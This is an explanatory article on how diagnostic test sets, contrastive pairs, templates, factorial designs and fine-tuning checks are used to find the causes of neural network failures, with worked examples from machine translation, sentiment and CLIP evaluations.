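# Diagnostic test sets for finding why neural networks fail

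## Why an average score cannot name a cause

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers that govern those steps (the network's weights) by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the right ones. Researchers then usually try the network on a test set of new items and report the share it gets right. That average measures how often the network fails but doesn't identify the reason. To look for the reason, researchers use diagnostic test sets, in which they design the items so that success or failure depends, as far as possible, on one named feature or ability, such as handling negation or translating long sentences. They combine these test sets with experiments in which they alter part of the network,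 retrain it or read its internal numbers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 50 of them contain some feature F. Model A makes 50 errors scattered over the whole test, while model B fails on exactly the 50 items with F. Both score 95%. The difference appears only when the items with F are scored separately, as a slice (the part of a test set whose items share a stated property). If A's errors fall at random, A should miss two or three items in that slice, while B misses all 50. The chance that 50 random errors would land on precisely those items is about 1 in $10^{85}$, so B's failures must be related to F or to something that occurs with it. A's errors may have causes too, but this test doesn't show where to look for them.

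Even for B, the slice links the errors to feature F but doesn't show what causes them. F may never have occurred in the training examples, the network may have no way to encode it, or the answer key may be wrong on those 50 items.

### Four faults inside a network

A network does its arithmetic in stages called layers. Each layer takes in one or more lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes new ones on. A representation is the set of numbers that stand for the input at a given stage. Language networks first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector for each token in a table. Many networks then use an encoder to turn the input into a representation and a decoder to produce the output from that representation one token at a time. In an English-to-French translation system, the encoder processes the English sentence and the decoder writes the French one.

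A bottleneck is a stage whose fixed size or shape limits how much information can pass through it. The experiments in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) deliberately create one by compressing an encoder's whole output into a single vector of D numbers, which is then the input for every later task. They vary D while keeping the encoder's design the same. If scores rise with D, the narrow vector was limiting them.

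A missing representation is a feature that the task needs but the network's input format or layers never make explicit. For example, the look-up table for tokens gives the word "dog" the same vector wherever it appears. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the token vectors therefore lack positions, and that designers typically add a second set of vectors to supply them. Without the second set, the token vectors don't show which word came first.

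Lost information is information in the input that no later stage can recover. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the pair "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist". A system that starts by reducing each sentence to its word counts gives both the same representation, so later stages cannot recover who killed whom.

Information is unused when it can be recovered from a representation but does not affect the answer as it should. *Memory Tokens* (2025) adjusted a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce a whole sentence from it, but could not get the model to use the same vector for any other task without further training. Even this may not be a case of unused information. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studied vectors of this kind and found that they take up 20 to 60% of the attention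 in a model's middle layers. It suggests that the vector may force the text out by "brittle steering" and hold little that the model could use flexibly. Recovering a sentence from a vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector stores it in a usable form.

### What a root-cause claim asserts

A root cause is a factor whose change, with everything else held fixed, would remove the failures in question. Someone who says that a bottleneck causes the errors on long sentences is therefore predicting that widening the bottleneck, without changing the data, the training or anything else, would remove those errors. A rival cause is another factor that would produce the same failures, and five kinds are common.

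- The training data may contain too few examples with the feature, or none.
- Optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may fall short. Some setting of the weights would solve the task, and training stops too early or never finds it.
- The model may simply be too small, in which case the hardest slice may suffer first whatever its special feature.
- The prompt or the answer format may get in the way. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), on language models that work under a cap on tokens, treats completion and correctness as separate outcomes. A tester who marks every unfinished answer as wrong will mistake a tight cap for bad reasoning.
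- The items themselves may be faulty, with a wrong answer key or an unreadable question.

Some recent systems draw text as an image and compress the image into a few vectors to save computation on long documents. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) points out that end-to-end scores on document tests make it hard to tell whether such a system fails because the vectors are full or because the text was drawn poorly.

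### The fixed-length vector in machine translation

The best-known early attribution of this sort comes from 2014, when several groups began translating with a single encoder-decoder network. The encoder was usually a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and updates one vector, its hidden state, after each word. The final state represented the whole sentence and had the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

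Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained two English-to-French systems on sentence pairs of at most 30 words. One used a recurrent encoder, and the other merged neighbouring words step by step until a single vector remained. The team plotted each system's BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one, against sentence length. Both systems did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on long ones. Moses, an older type of system that translates using a table of phrase pairs, tended to score higher on longer sentences. This makes it hard to blame the drop on the long sentences being impossible to translate or badly made.

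Cho and colleagues called it "the most obvious explanatory hypothesis" that the vector had too little capacity for a long sentence, but their results left other causes possible. Scores declined in the same way with two very different encoders, so they suspected the decoder, which both systems shared. They had trained neither network to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. Scores also fell as the number of words outside the system's 30,000-word vocabulary rose, and longer sentences are more likely to contain such words. Some reference translations were faulty: one turned 1,000 feet into 30 km, and another added "à Moscou" to a sentence about weapons that named no city. They could partly rule out a lack of long training sentences, because the trend was similar when they trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

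Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-length vector was a bottleneck and designed a network without it. Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the sentence and one backwards. At each source word j the two hidden states together form a vector $h_j$ of 2,000 numbers, and the system keeps all of these vectors. Before the decoder produces output word i, a small extra network compares the decoder's current state $s_{i-1}$ with every $h_j$ and assigns a score $e_{ij}$. The scores become weights that sum to one, and the weights give a fresh summary $c_i$ of the source sentence:

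$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

This mechanism, called attention, makes the stored representation grow with the input, from 20,000 numbers for a ten-word sentence to 100,000 for a fifty-word one.

The team trained each design twice on the same corpus, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. The BLEU scores on all 3,003 test sentences were as follows.

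| Longest training sentence | Fixed-length vector | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The length curves were more informative than these averages. Quality dropped steeply with the fixed-length vector as sentences got longer, but the attention network with the 50-word limit showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more.

Training each design with two sentence-length limits tested a rival explanation, that the networks had seen too few long sentences in training. If that were the only cause, the fixed-vector network with the 50-word limit should have beaten the attention network with the 30-word limit, but it lost by 17.82 to 21.50. More training does not explain the attention networks' advantage either, since in about 110 hours each, the 30-word attention network made 471,000 weight updates and the 30-word fixed-vector network made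 846,000. The table also shows that the training sentences mattered, because the higher limit added 3.9 points to the fixed-vector design and 5.3 to the attention design. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, later found that sentence length is a training-data problem as well. Attention also helped at every length, though most on long sentences, which fits the bottleneck explanation badly because a vector that is too small only for long sentences would not hold back short ones.

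The diagnosis included a slice by one property, a comparison system that did not fail on that slice, a proposed mechanism, a change to the architecture, and a second test on the same kind of slice. But neither team varied the size of the vector alone or examined the vector to see whether it still contained the details missing from the translation. In one test sentence that Bahdanau and colleagues print, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector network rendered this as "based on his state of health". The French would look the same whether the encoder had lost the detail or the decoder had strayed from the source late in a long output.

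The change of architecture cannot show whether limited storage was the cause, because attention altered much more than the amount of storage. It came with a backward-running encoder and an extra scoring network, and it gave the decoder a new summary for each word. It also made training easier. *Training Deeper Neural Machine Translation Models with Transparent Attention* (2018) describes how, without attention, the error signal that adjusts the weights travels back through the decoder's steps, the bottleneck and then the encoder's steps, losing some strength at each. Attention gives the signal a direct path from the decoder to the top of the encoder.

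There was evidence from the start for the rival explanation, that optimisation was at fault. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) also used a fixed-length vector, though a larger one of 8,000 numbers, and expected their network to fail on long sentences. Its translations got no worse on sentences of up to 35 words and only slightly worse on the longest ones. They attributed this to feeding in the source sentence backwards, which puts its first words close to the first words of the translation and makes it easier for training to get started. Reversal raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and helped long sentences in particular, without changing the vector's size. At least in that network, a good part of the trouble with long sentences therefore came from training.

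Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) kept the network the same and changed the input. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, they cut each sentence into pieces, translated the pieces separately and joined the results. BLEU rose from 13.92 to 20.86, and quality no longer dropped for sentences longer than 30 words. All three explanations predict this improvement, because cutting a sentence reduces how much the vector must hold, shortens the decoder's output and brings each piece back to the lengths in the training data.

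Even so, *Machine Translation at Booking.com* (2017) stated the conjecture more firmly, calling the limits of the fixed-size vector "the primary cause" of poor long translations. In the same year, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that a system with attention still performed worse than a phrase-based one on sentences of 60 tokens or more, and that its translations were too short for sentences beyond 80 tokens.

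Later experiments tested some of these factors separately. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) reported 22.47 BLEU with its best attention variant, 11.57 when the decoder received a fixed vector at every step, and 9.98 when it received the encoder's final state only at the start. Britz and colleagues took the size of the gap, together with larger training updates in the attention models, as a sign that attention works more like a "weighted skip connection" (a shortcut for the training signal) than like a memory. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (Cífka and Bojar, 2018) kept the sentence representation at 600 numbers and varied how the decoder accessed it. The score was 23.8 BLEU when the decoder received the representation once at the start, 26.9 when it received it at every step, and 33.4 when it used attention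 to choose among 12 parts of it, each a different weighted summary of the sentence. Making that last representation four times larger added only 1.4 points. The decoder's access to the representation therefore mattered far more than the representation's size, but the test sentences were image captions of about 12 words, which require little capacity from any vector.

It also matters what "capacity" means. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper bound on the number of tokens L that a vector can determine:

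$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where d is the count of numbers in the vector, b the bits in each, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For the 1,000-unit encoder of 2014, with its 30,000 words and a modest 16 bits per number, the bound comes to more than 1,000 words. No ordinary sentence comes near that. By optimising a vector separately for each text, Kuratov and colleagues got a language model to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, whereas encoders that must handle any text they receive typically manage lossless compression of no more than about ten to one. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) makes the same distinction: what is usable in practice depends on how well the compressor encodes and how well the receiving model can use the result. So if the vector of 2014 was too small, it was too small for what training had taught the encoder to write and the decoder to read,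 and the raw count of bits was not the limit.

*A Systematic Study of Inner-Attention-Based Sentence Representations in NMT* (Vázquez et al., 2020) comes closest to the missing experiment. It kept attention in the decoder but limited it to a fixed number k of summary vectors, whatever the length of the sentence. Increasing k from 1 to 50 raised English-to-German BLEU from 15.04 to 21.87, compared with 22.72 for ordinary attention. The larger representations helped long sentences in particular. With many summaries, the network matched ordinary attention on sentences of up to 45 words, and the remaining gap seemed to come entirely from longer ones. This is good evidence that a fixed size hurts very long sentences, even when the decoder has a better way of reading the representation. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a larger k also gives the decoder more separate summaries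 to choose from.

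## How test items are built to isolate one feature

A subset of ordinary test sentences, such as the long ones in Cho and colleagues' test, can combine several possible causes of failure. To separate these causes, researchers build their own test items. They write sentences by hand, pair a correct item with a copy that contains one error, fill templates from word lists, or systematically vary several factors.

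### Hand-written challenge sentences

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 short English sentences for systems to translate into French. Each contains one construction that works differently in the two languages. In "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", for example, the French verb must be plural to agree with "calls", although the singular "mother" is closer to it. A judge answers a single question about the translation, in this case whether the verb agrees with its subject. The judge ignores other mistakes and abstains if the translation avoids the construction altogether.

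To exclude other causes of failure, Isabelle and colleagues kept the sentences short and, with two exceptions, used only words that occurred at least 100 times in the training corpus. Three bilingual judges saw the outputs of the four systems together, unlabelled and in random order, so that they could not favour a system they knew. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the outputs.

| System | Challenge sentences correct | BLEU on ordinary text |
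|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 31% | 34.2 |
| Phrase-based, with extra French text | 32% | 36.5 |
| Neural, with attention | 53% | 36.9 |
| Google's neural system | 68% | not reported |

The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its challenge score by only 1 point. The neural system scored 0.4 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system with the extra text, and 21 points higher on the challenge sentences.

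The finer categories show which constructions fail. No system correctly swapped the subject and object to turn "John misses Mary" into "Mary manque à John". French also has to move the preposition in sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich". Google's system translated all six such sentences correctly, and the smaller neural system translated none correctly. The test results don't identify the cause of that difference, because Google's system had both 100 to 1,000 times more training data and at least eight times as many layers.

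An expert must write every item, and people must judge every output. Each translation direction also needs its own set. For example, English "know" can become "savoir" or "connaître" in French, but both French verbs become "know" in English. For *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) therefore wrote another 506 sentences, and this time they judged the outputs themselves.

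### Contrastive pairs

Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, replaced the human judge with the network's own probabilities. A translation network can assign a probability to any translation, including one it didn't produce. Sennrich's program takes a human translation and makes a copy with one error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. The result is a minimal pair, two items that differ only in the feature under test, and in translation research it is usually known as a contrastive pair. The network passes if it gives the correct version the higher score:

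$$\text{score}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

Here X is the source sentence, Y is the translation, |Y| is its length in tokens, and each term is the log-probability of one token given the source and the tokens before it.

This procedure gave Sennrich 97,000 English-to-German pairs, which he named LingEval97. For agreement errors, the program also records how many words separate the subject from the verb. Sennrich used the set to compare a network that works with pieces of words and one that works with single characters. Their BLEU scores were close, at 26.7 and 26.2. Their agreement scores were also close when subject and verb were adjacent, at 95.2% and 94.5%. When more than 15 words separated them, the word-piece network scored 90.7% and the character network 82.3%. The character network did better on the spelling of unfamiliar names, at 98.3% against 96.1%.

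A contrastive pair measures how a network ranks two given translations, but the network's own translation may differ from both. In one of Sennrich's examples, the human translator put the object first ("Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski"). The character network gave a higher probability to the version with an incorrect plural verb, but its own translation used the ordinary word order and had the correct verb.

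Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading this can be by testing claims they had good reason to think false. One claim was that translation networks tend to replace German nouns with "Ding" ("thing"). Small networks trained on the output of larger ones gave the "Ding" version the higher score in 5.3% of pairs, although networks hardly ever produce such sentences. The rate fell to 1.3% when Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations, whose wording is closer to what a network produces.

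The same change raised accuracy on a real type of error, the loss of the negative prefix "un-", from 78.3% to 93.9%. Much of the apparent trouble with negation therefore probably came from the unfamiliar wording of the human translations. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-generated pairs for predicting what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text.

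### A test of the path-length explanation

Contrastive pairs let researchers test a popular explanation of why newer translation networks did better than recurrent ones. In a recurrent network, information about a subject must pass through n updates to reach a verb n words later. A convolutional network combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours in a window of k words, layer after layer, and needs only $\lceil n/(k-1) \rceil$ steps. A Transformer uses self-attention, in which each word's vector draws directly on those of all the other words in the sentence, so one step is enough. For words 12 apart and a window of three, the path lengths are 12, 6 and 1. Designers of both newer architectures argued that shorter paths make links between distant words easier to learn.

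Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Why Self-Attention?* that this argument was theoretical and that nobody had tested it in translation. They proposed a rival explanation, that the newer networks are better at extracting the meaning of words. The two explanations predict gains on different items, so the team used two test sets.

To test links between distant words, the study used the agreement pairs from LingEval97 in which more than ten words separate subject and verb. To test word meaning, it used ContraWSD, a set of 7,200 ambiguous German nouns in context. "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people. If the correct English translation has "line", the wrong versions have "snake" or "serpent", and the network must score the correct version above all of them.

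The team trained the three architectures with the same software, the same 5.9 million sentence pairs and, where possible, the same settings. After publication, they repeated the experiment with more similar networks, giving all three architectures the parts that Transformers contain besides self-attention, such as several attention calculations done side by side and extra processing layers.

| Network | Distant agreement, original | Distant agreement, matched | Word sense, original | Word sense, matched |
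|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1% | 96.9% | 84.0% | 88.1% |
| Convolutional | 84.9% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| Transformer | 97.1% | 96.6% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The convolutional network's results are the clearest evidence against the path-length explanation. Its paths are half as long as the recurrent network's, but it made three times as many agreement errors.

That failure alone could have come from poor training, too small a network or a software fault. Any of these should also have lowered the word-sense score, but there the convolutional network was only 1.7 points behind the recurrent network, and its English-to-German BLEU score was slightly higher. Comparing the two test sets therefore rules out a general weakness, which neither set could do alone, and suggests a problem specific to distant links. Tang and colleagues traced part of this problem to the size of the network's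 window, since widening it from three words to seven raised agreement from 84.9% to 91.3% without improving BLEU.

The contrast is less convincing for the Transformer. It made 41% fewer agreement errors and 39% fewer word-sense errors than the recurrent network, as one would also expect from a network that is better overall. Tang and colleagues concluded that its strength lies in meaning, and its lead was larger on word sense (6.3 points) than on agreement (2.0 points), but the recurrent network made few agreement errors, which left little room for improvement.

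When the networks were matched, the Transformer's lead on word sense shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0, so most of it came from parts that a recurrent network can also use. The recurrent network was marginally ahead on distant agreement. This gives little support to path length as the reason for the Transformer's success, at least for agreement in translation.

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, checked whether the word-sense scores carry over to real output by having the original networks translate most of the same sentences. The recurrent network got 76.3% of the ambiguous nouns right and the Transformer 82.3%, each about 8 points lower than in the contrastive test. The automatic check had missed some correct translations, and counting those by hand raised the scores to 80.2% and 85.5%. The contrastive scores were therefore too high for both networks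 but ranked them correctly.

### Templates

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that produces test items in bulk. A tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot, and a program generates every combination. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns would give 1,000 sentences. A sentiment classifier should label all such sentences negative, but Google's commercial classifier failed on 76.4% of those in the paper.

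CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, like the one above. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make the tweet more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no answer key because they compare two outputs of the same model. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies this kind of software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

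A model can fail on a template for reasons other than the feature the template is named for, and a matching test without that feature can help show this. A classifier built on the language model BERT failed on 98.4% of neutral sentences with a negation, such as "This aircraft is not private", but it also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without one. Its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it had never learned to answer "neutral". Microsoft's commercial classifier failed on 40.4% of the negated neutral sentences and on none of the plain ones, which suggests a problem with negation.

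The words that fill a template can matter as much as the template itself. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model failed 89.1% of the time when the first name was a man's and the second a woman's, but 3.2% of the time when the order was reversed. A tester who used only one order would have concluded that the model either cannot handle negation or handles it almost perfectly. Testing both orders shows that the model relies on a stereotype about doctors.

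In a user study, 18 practitioners tested a model for two hours. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average, those given CheckList's list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those given both the list and the templates found 6.2, so most of the improvement came from the list.

### Varying several factors at once

A factorial design varies several features together, so that one set of items can show the effect of each feature and of their combinations. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applies the idea to networks that process images. A program draws images with chosen settings for shape, size, position and so on, and Sarkar records the network's loss on each image, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. For each factor j, Sarkar groups the images by setting and calculates

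$$F_j = \frac{\text{MS}_{\text{between}}}{\text{MS}_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator measures how far apart the groups' average losses are, and the denominator measures how much the losses vary within each group. If the factor makes no difference to the loss, F is close to 1.

To check the method, Sarkar planted two faults in the training data for a network that names the shape in a simple drawing. The drawings came from dSprites, a collection in which shape, size, orientation and position vary independently. In the 30,000 training images, the horizontal position was always enough to identify the shape, and only a few of the 40 orientations occurred. The horizontal position was a shortcut, a cue that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested.

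Sarkar then measured F on 5,000 balanced images. Orientation had an F of 45.9 and horizontal position 2.1, both statistically significant. But size, which Sarkar had not tampered with, had an F of 5.8, so an investigator relying on F alone would have investigated size before horizontal position, the planted shortcut.

F is a poor guide to a factor's importance, partly because it depends on how many settings the factor has. Horizontal position has 32 settings and size has 6. If all of them occurred in the 5,000 images, position accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in loss and size for about 0.6%.

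A deeper problem is that Sarkar's analysis also looks at one factor at a time, while the shortcut shows up in the combination of position and shape, which statisticians call an interaction. A network that guessed the shape from the position would be right on about a third of the balanced images at every position, so its average loss would hardly change from one position to the next.

Retraining with 3,000 images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of images drawn at random from the balanced collection raised it to 82.4%, and images that varied all the irrelevant factors widely raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats these two results as ideal reference points because they draw on the full balanced data. Anyone who can generate images at will has such data, though, so in this experiment the diagnosis helped explain the failure but did not lead to the best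 repair.

Testing every combination of settings soon takes many items, since five factors with two settings each already give 32 combinations. A fractional design uses only some of these, but its results cannot separate certain effects, a problem called aliasing. With eight images for five such factors, some main effects (the effects of individual factors) are mixed with interactions between two factors, so Sarkar is mistaken to suggest that eight images are enough to keep each main effect separate from the others.

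To see why, write each setting as +1 or −1 and use all eight combinations of factors A, B and C. The settings of D and E must be derived from these three, for example as D = AB and E = AC. Let A be negation, B sentence length and D rare words. With D = AB, an item has rare words exactly when it is both long and negated or neither. Suppose a network fails on every sentence that is both long and negated, and on no others. It will fail on half of the items with rare words and on none of the items without them. The analysis would identify rare words as a cause of the failures, although they have no effect.

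Four factors do fit into eight runs. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) sets D = ABC, which keeps the main effects clear of two-factor interactions. Five factors need sixteen runs. The mistake does not affect Sarkar's results, because the experiments used hundreds or thousands of balanced images.

### Chance, shortcuts and faulty items

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score, which is 50% when there are two options. The correct option must also appear in a random position, or a model that always picks the first option could score 100% or 0%. Order can affect real models too. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the two questions in a test of whether questions mean the same thing, 4.4% of one model's answers and 2.2% of another's changed.

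Testers look for shortcuts by removing the input the answer should depend on and running the test again. If a model scores well above chance without that input, the items contain some other cue to the answer.

This check revealed a flaw in a group of tests for CLIP, a family of networks that score how well a caption matches an image. The tests were meant to measure composition, the ability to tell "a girl in white facing a man in black" from the same phrase with the colours exchanged. Each item had an image, a correct caption and a wrong caption made by a program that replaced, swapped or shuffled words. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave only the captions to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, one of these models beat all 17 CLIP networks. Some wrong captions, such as "The grass is eating the horse", can be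 rejected without seeing the image.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement set of 7,512 items, also named SugarCrepe. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed those that fit the image. For each remaining item, the team calculated how much more plausible and grammatical the correct caption was than the wrong one. They then discarded items until the wrong caption had the advantage as often, and by the same amounts, as the correct one. The two text-only models' scores fell to between 49% and 50%. Training on wrong captions of the old kind had raised networks' scores by 17 points on old items with a replaced word, but it raised them by less than 4 points on the new ones.

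The repair did not work. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a network on captions alone. It scored 79% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for a standard CLIP network, and reached 82% after further training on captions from the collection that SugarCrepe draws on.

Length was one of the cues, because some wrong captions are correct captions with something added, and each extra word lowers a sentence's total log-probability. By comparing these totals, the language model LLaMA picked the right caption in 93.6% of the items with an added attribute, but in 51.6% when Udandarao and colleagues divided the totals by length. Filtering with particular models removes only the cues those models can detect. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter scored 52.7%, but two closely related models scored about 68%.

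A shortcut casts more doubt on a high score than on a low one. When SugarCrepe's wrong caption swaps two objects, the CLIP network scores 61.4% and the best text-only baseline scores 75.2%. A cue in the text cannot explain CLIP's poor score. When the wrong caption replaces one object with another, CLIP scores 90.9% and the best text-only baseline scores 71.6%, so CLIP must be getting some of those answers from the image. The baseline is therefore worth running on each slice as well as on the whole set.

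Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same source, using several of each, and having models match several images to several captions. Winoground, a hand-made set of 400 items, already uses this kind of matching. Each item has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. A model that ignores the images will rank the captions the same way for both, so it must get one image wrong. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption in different words, and both correct captions must outscore the wrong one, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to a third.

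These designs make shortcuts harder to use, but they don't rule out other causes of failure. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that models may fail on Winoground because an object is small or out of focus.

People should therefore try the items too. They score between 97% and 100% on SugarCrepe, so its items are at least answerable. Sennrich examined 20 pairs per category that the best system had got wrong and estimated that a person could score between 98.5% and 99.9%, with the remaining pairs faulty or undecidable. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) describes a check on sentences that mix two languages, in which an annotator traced each faulty item to the first program in the production chain that had gone wrong.

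### How many items a slice needs

Even a perfect set of items is only a sample of the sentences or images that could have tested the feature. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 100 items has a margin of error of 9 points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

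Most slices in Isabelle and colleagues' challenge set contain between three and six sentences. A system with a true success rate of 37% would get three out of three right one time in twenty. Researchers can use such small slices to decide where to look, but not to establish that a system has mastered a construction. On the 7,200 word-sense items, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the matched Transformer's one-point lead is hard to interpret even before accounting for variation between training runs.

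The formula assumes that items are independent, but items from one template share their wording and may all fail for the same reason. A hundred sentences about doctors therefore leave much more uncertainty about negation in general than the formula gives. Adding names to the same template will not reduce that uncertainty much, so a tester would do better to write more templates.

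## Ruling out gaps in the training data

A test item that isolates one feature can still mislead a researcher about why a model fails, because the model may never have seen such items in training. The sentiment classifier trained without a neutral label is an example. Such a failure is weak evidence about what the network could learn. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed training the model a little more on some of the items it fails, then checking whether it stops failing on others of the same kind.

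### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on new examples. Liu and colleagues first train a model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original and diagnostic test sets, and the difference is the gap to explain. They then fine-tune the model on at most 1,000 diagnostic items, stopping when its score on a held-back part of the original data has not improved for five passes. Finally, they measure both accuracies again, using diagnostic items that were not in the fine-tuning sample. They distinguish three outcomes.

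- The gap closes and the original score holds. The model could learn the items from a few examples, so the original training data probably lacked them.
- Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in the model itself.
- The original score falls, whatever happens to the diagnostic score. The two datasets then conflict in some way, for instance because a shortcut works in one and fails in the other.

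They tried the method on six diagnostic sets, with two models for each. Five of the sets test natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The original data for these came from MultiNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. The two models were ESIM, which uses recurrent networks, and decomposable attention, which compares the words of the two sentences directly. The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, adds a misleading sentence to a passage in which the model must find the answer to a question.

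| Diagnostic set | Content of the items | Gap closed by fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | over 90% with 100 examples (ESIM) | stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | over 90% with 100 examples (ESIM) | stays high |
| Spelling errors | misspelt words | little | unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | little | unchanged |
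| Numerical reasoning | pairs of sentences with quantities | all, with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) | falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence after the passage | over 60% with 400 examples (BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model) | falls by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the word-overlap and negation sets are hard because of gaps in that data, and that the sets show little about how well the networks can handle meaning.

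### When the model adapts

A model can learn to do well on a diagnostic set without acquiring the ability the set is meant to test. Every item in the negation set ends with the same phrase, so a network can succeed by learning to ignore it. The network's improved accuracy shows that the phrase was causing the errors, but it doesn't show how well the network handles a "not" that changes a sentence's meaning.

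The numerical set is a worse case. It has 7,596 items, with equal numbers for each of the three labels, and Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of them correctly without using a single number:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (1,235 items, all correct).
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" (2,532 of 2,664 correct).
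- Otherwise answer "entailment" (2,466 of 3,697 correct).

A network that had learned the first rule would call most ordinary sentence pairs contradictions, which may be why accuracy on MultiNLI fell.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model had learned more than the patterns specific to one test set by making the fine-tuning items differ from the test items in controlled ways. They built 30 templates from sentences with numbers, paid people to write alternative wordings, and generated 602,000 pairs such as "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table". They could then fine-tune BERT on one range of numbers and test it on another, or fine-tune it on short, simple sentences and test it on long, complex ones. BERT failed to generalise across number ranges. Testing on the same range would not have revealed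 this, so the result partly contradicts the easy recovery that Liu and colleagues saw. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) describes a related check, in which researchers fine-tune a model on one diagnostic set and measure whether its scores on several others rise or fall.

In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last, so the suspected shortcut is position. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, made a second version with the sentences of each passage in random order. They fine-tuned a small question-answering model on items from the first version, either 700 random ones or the 500 on which its answers had varied most during a trial run. They scored the model by F1, a 0-to-100 measure of the overlap between its answer and the correct one.

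| Test set | Before | After 700 random items | After 500 selected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| Misleading sentence last | 71.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Sentences in random order | 69.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 |

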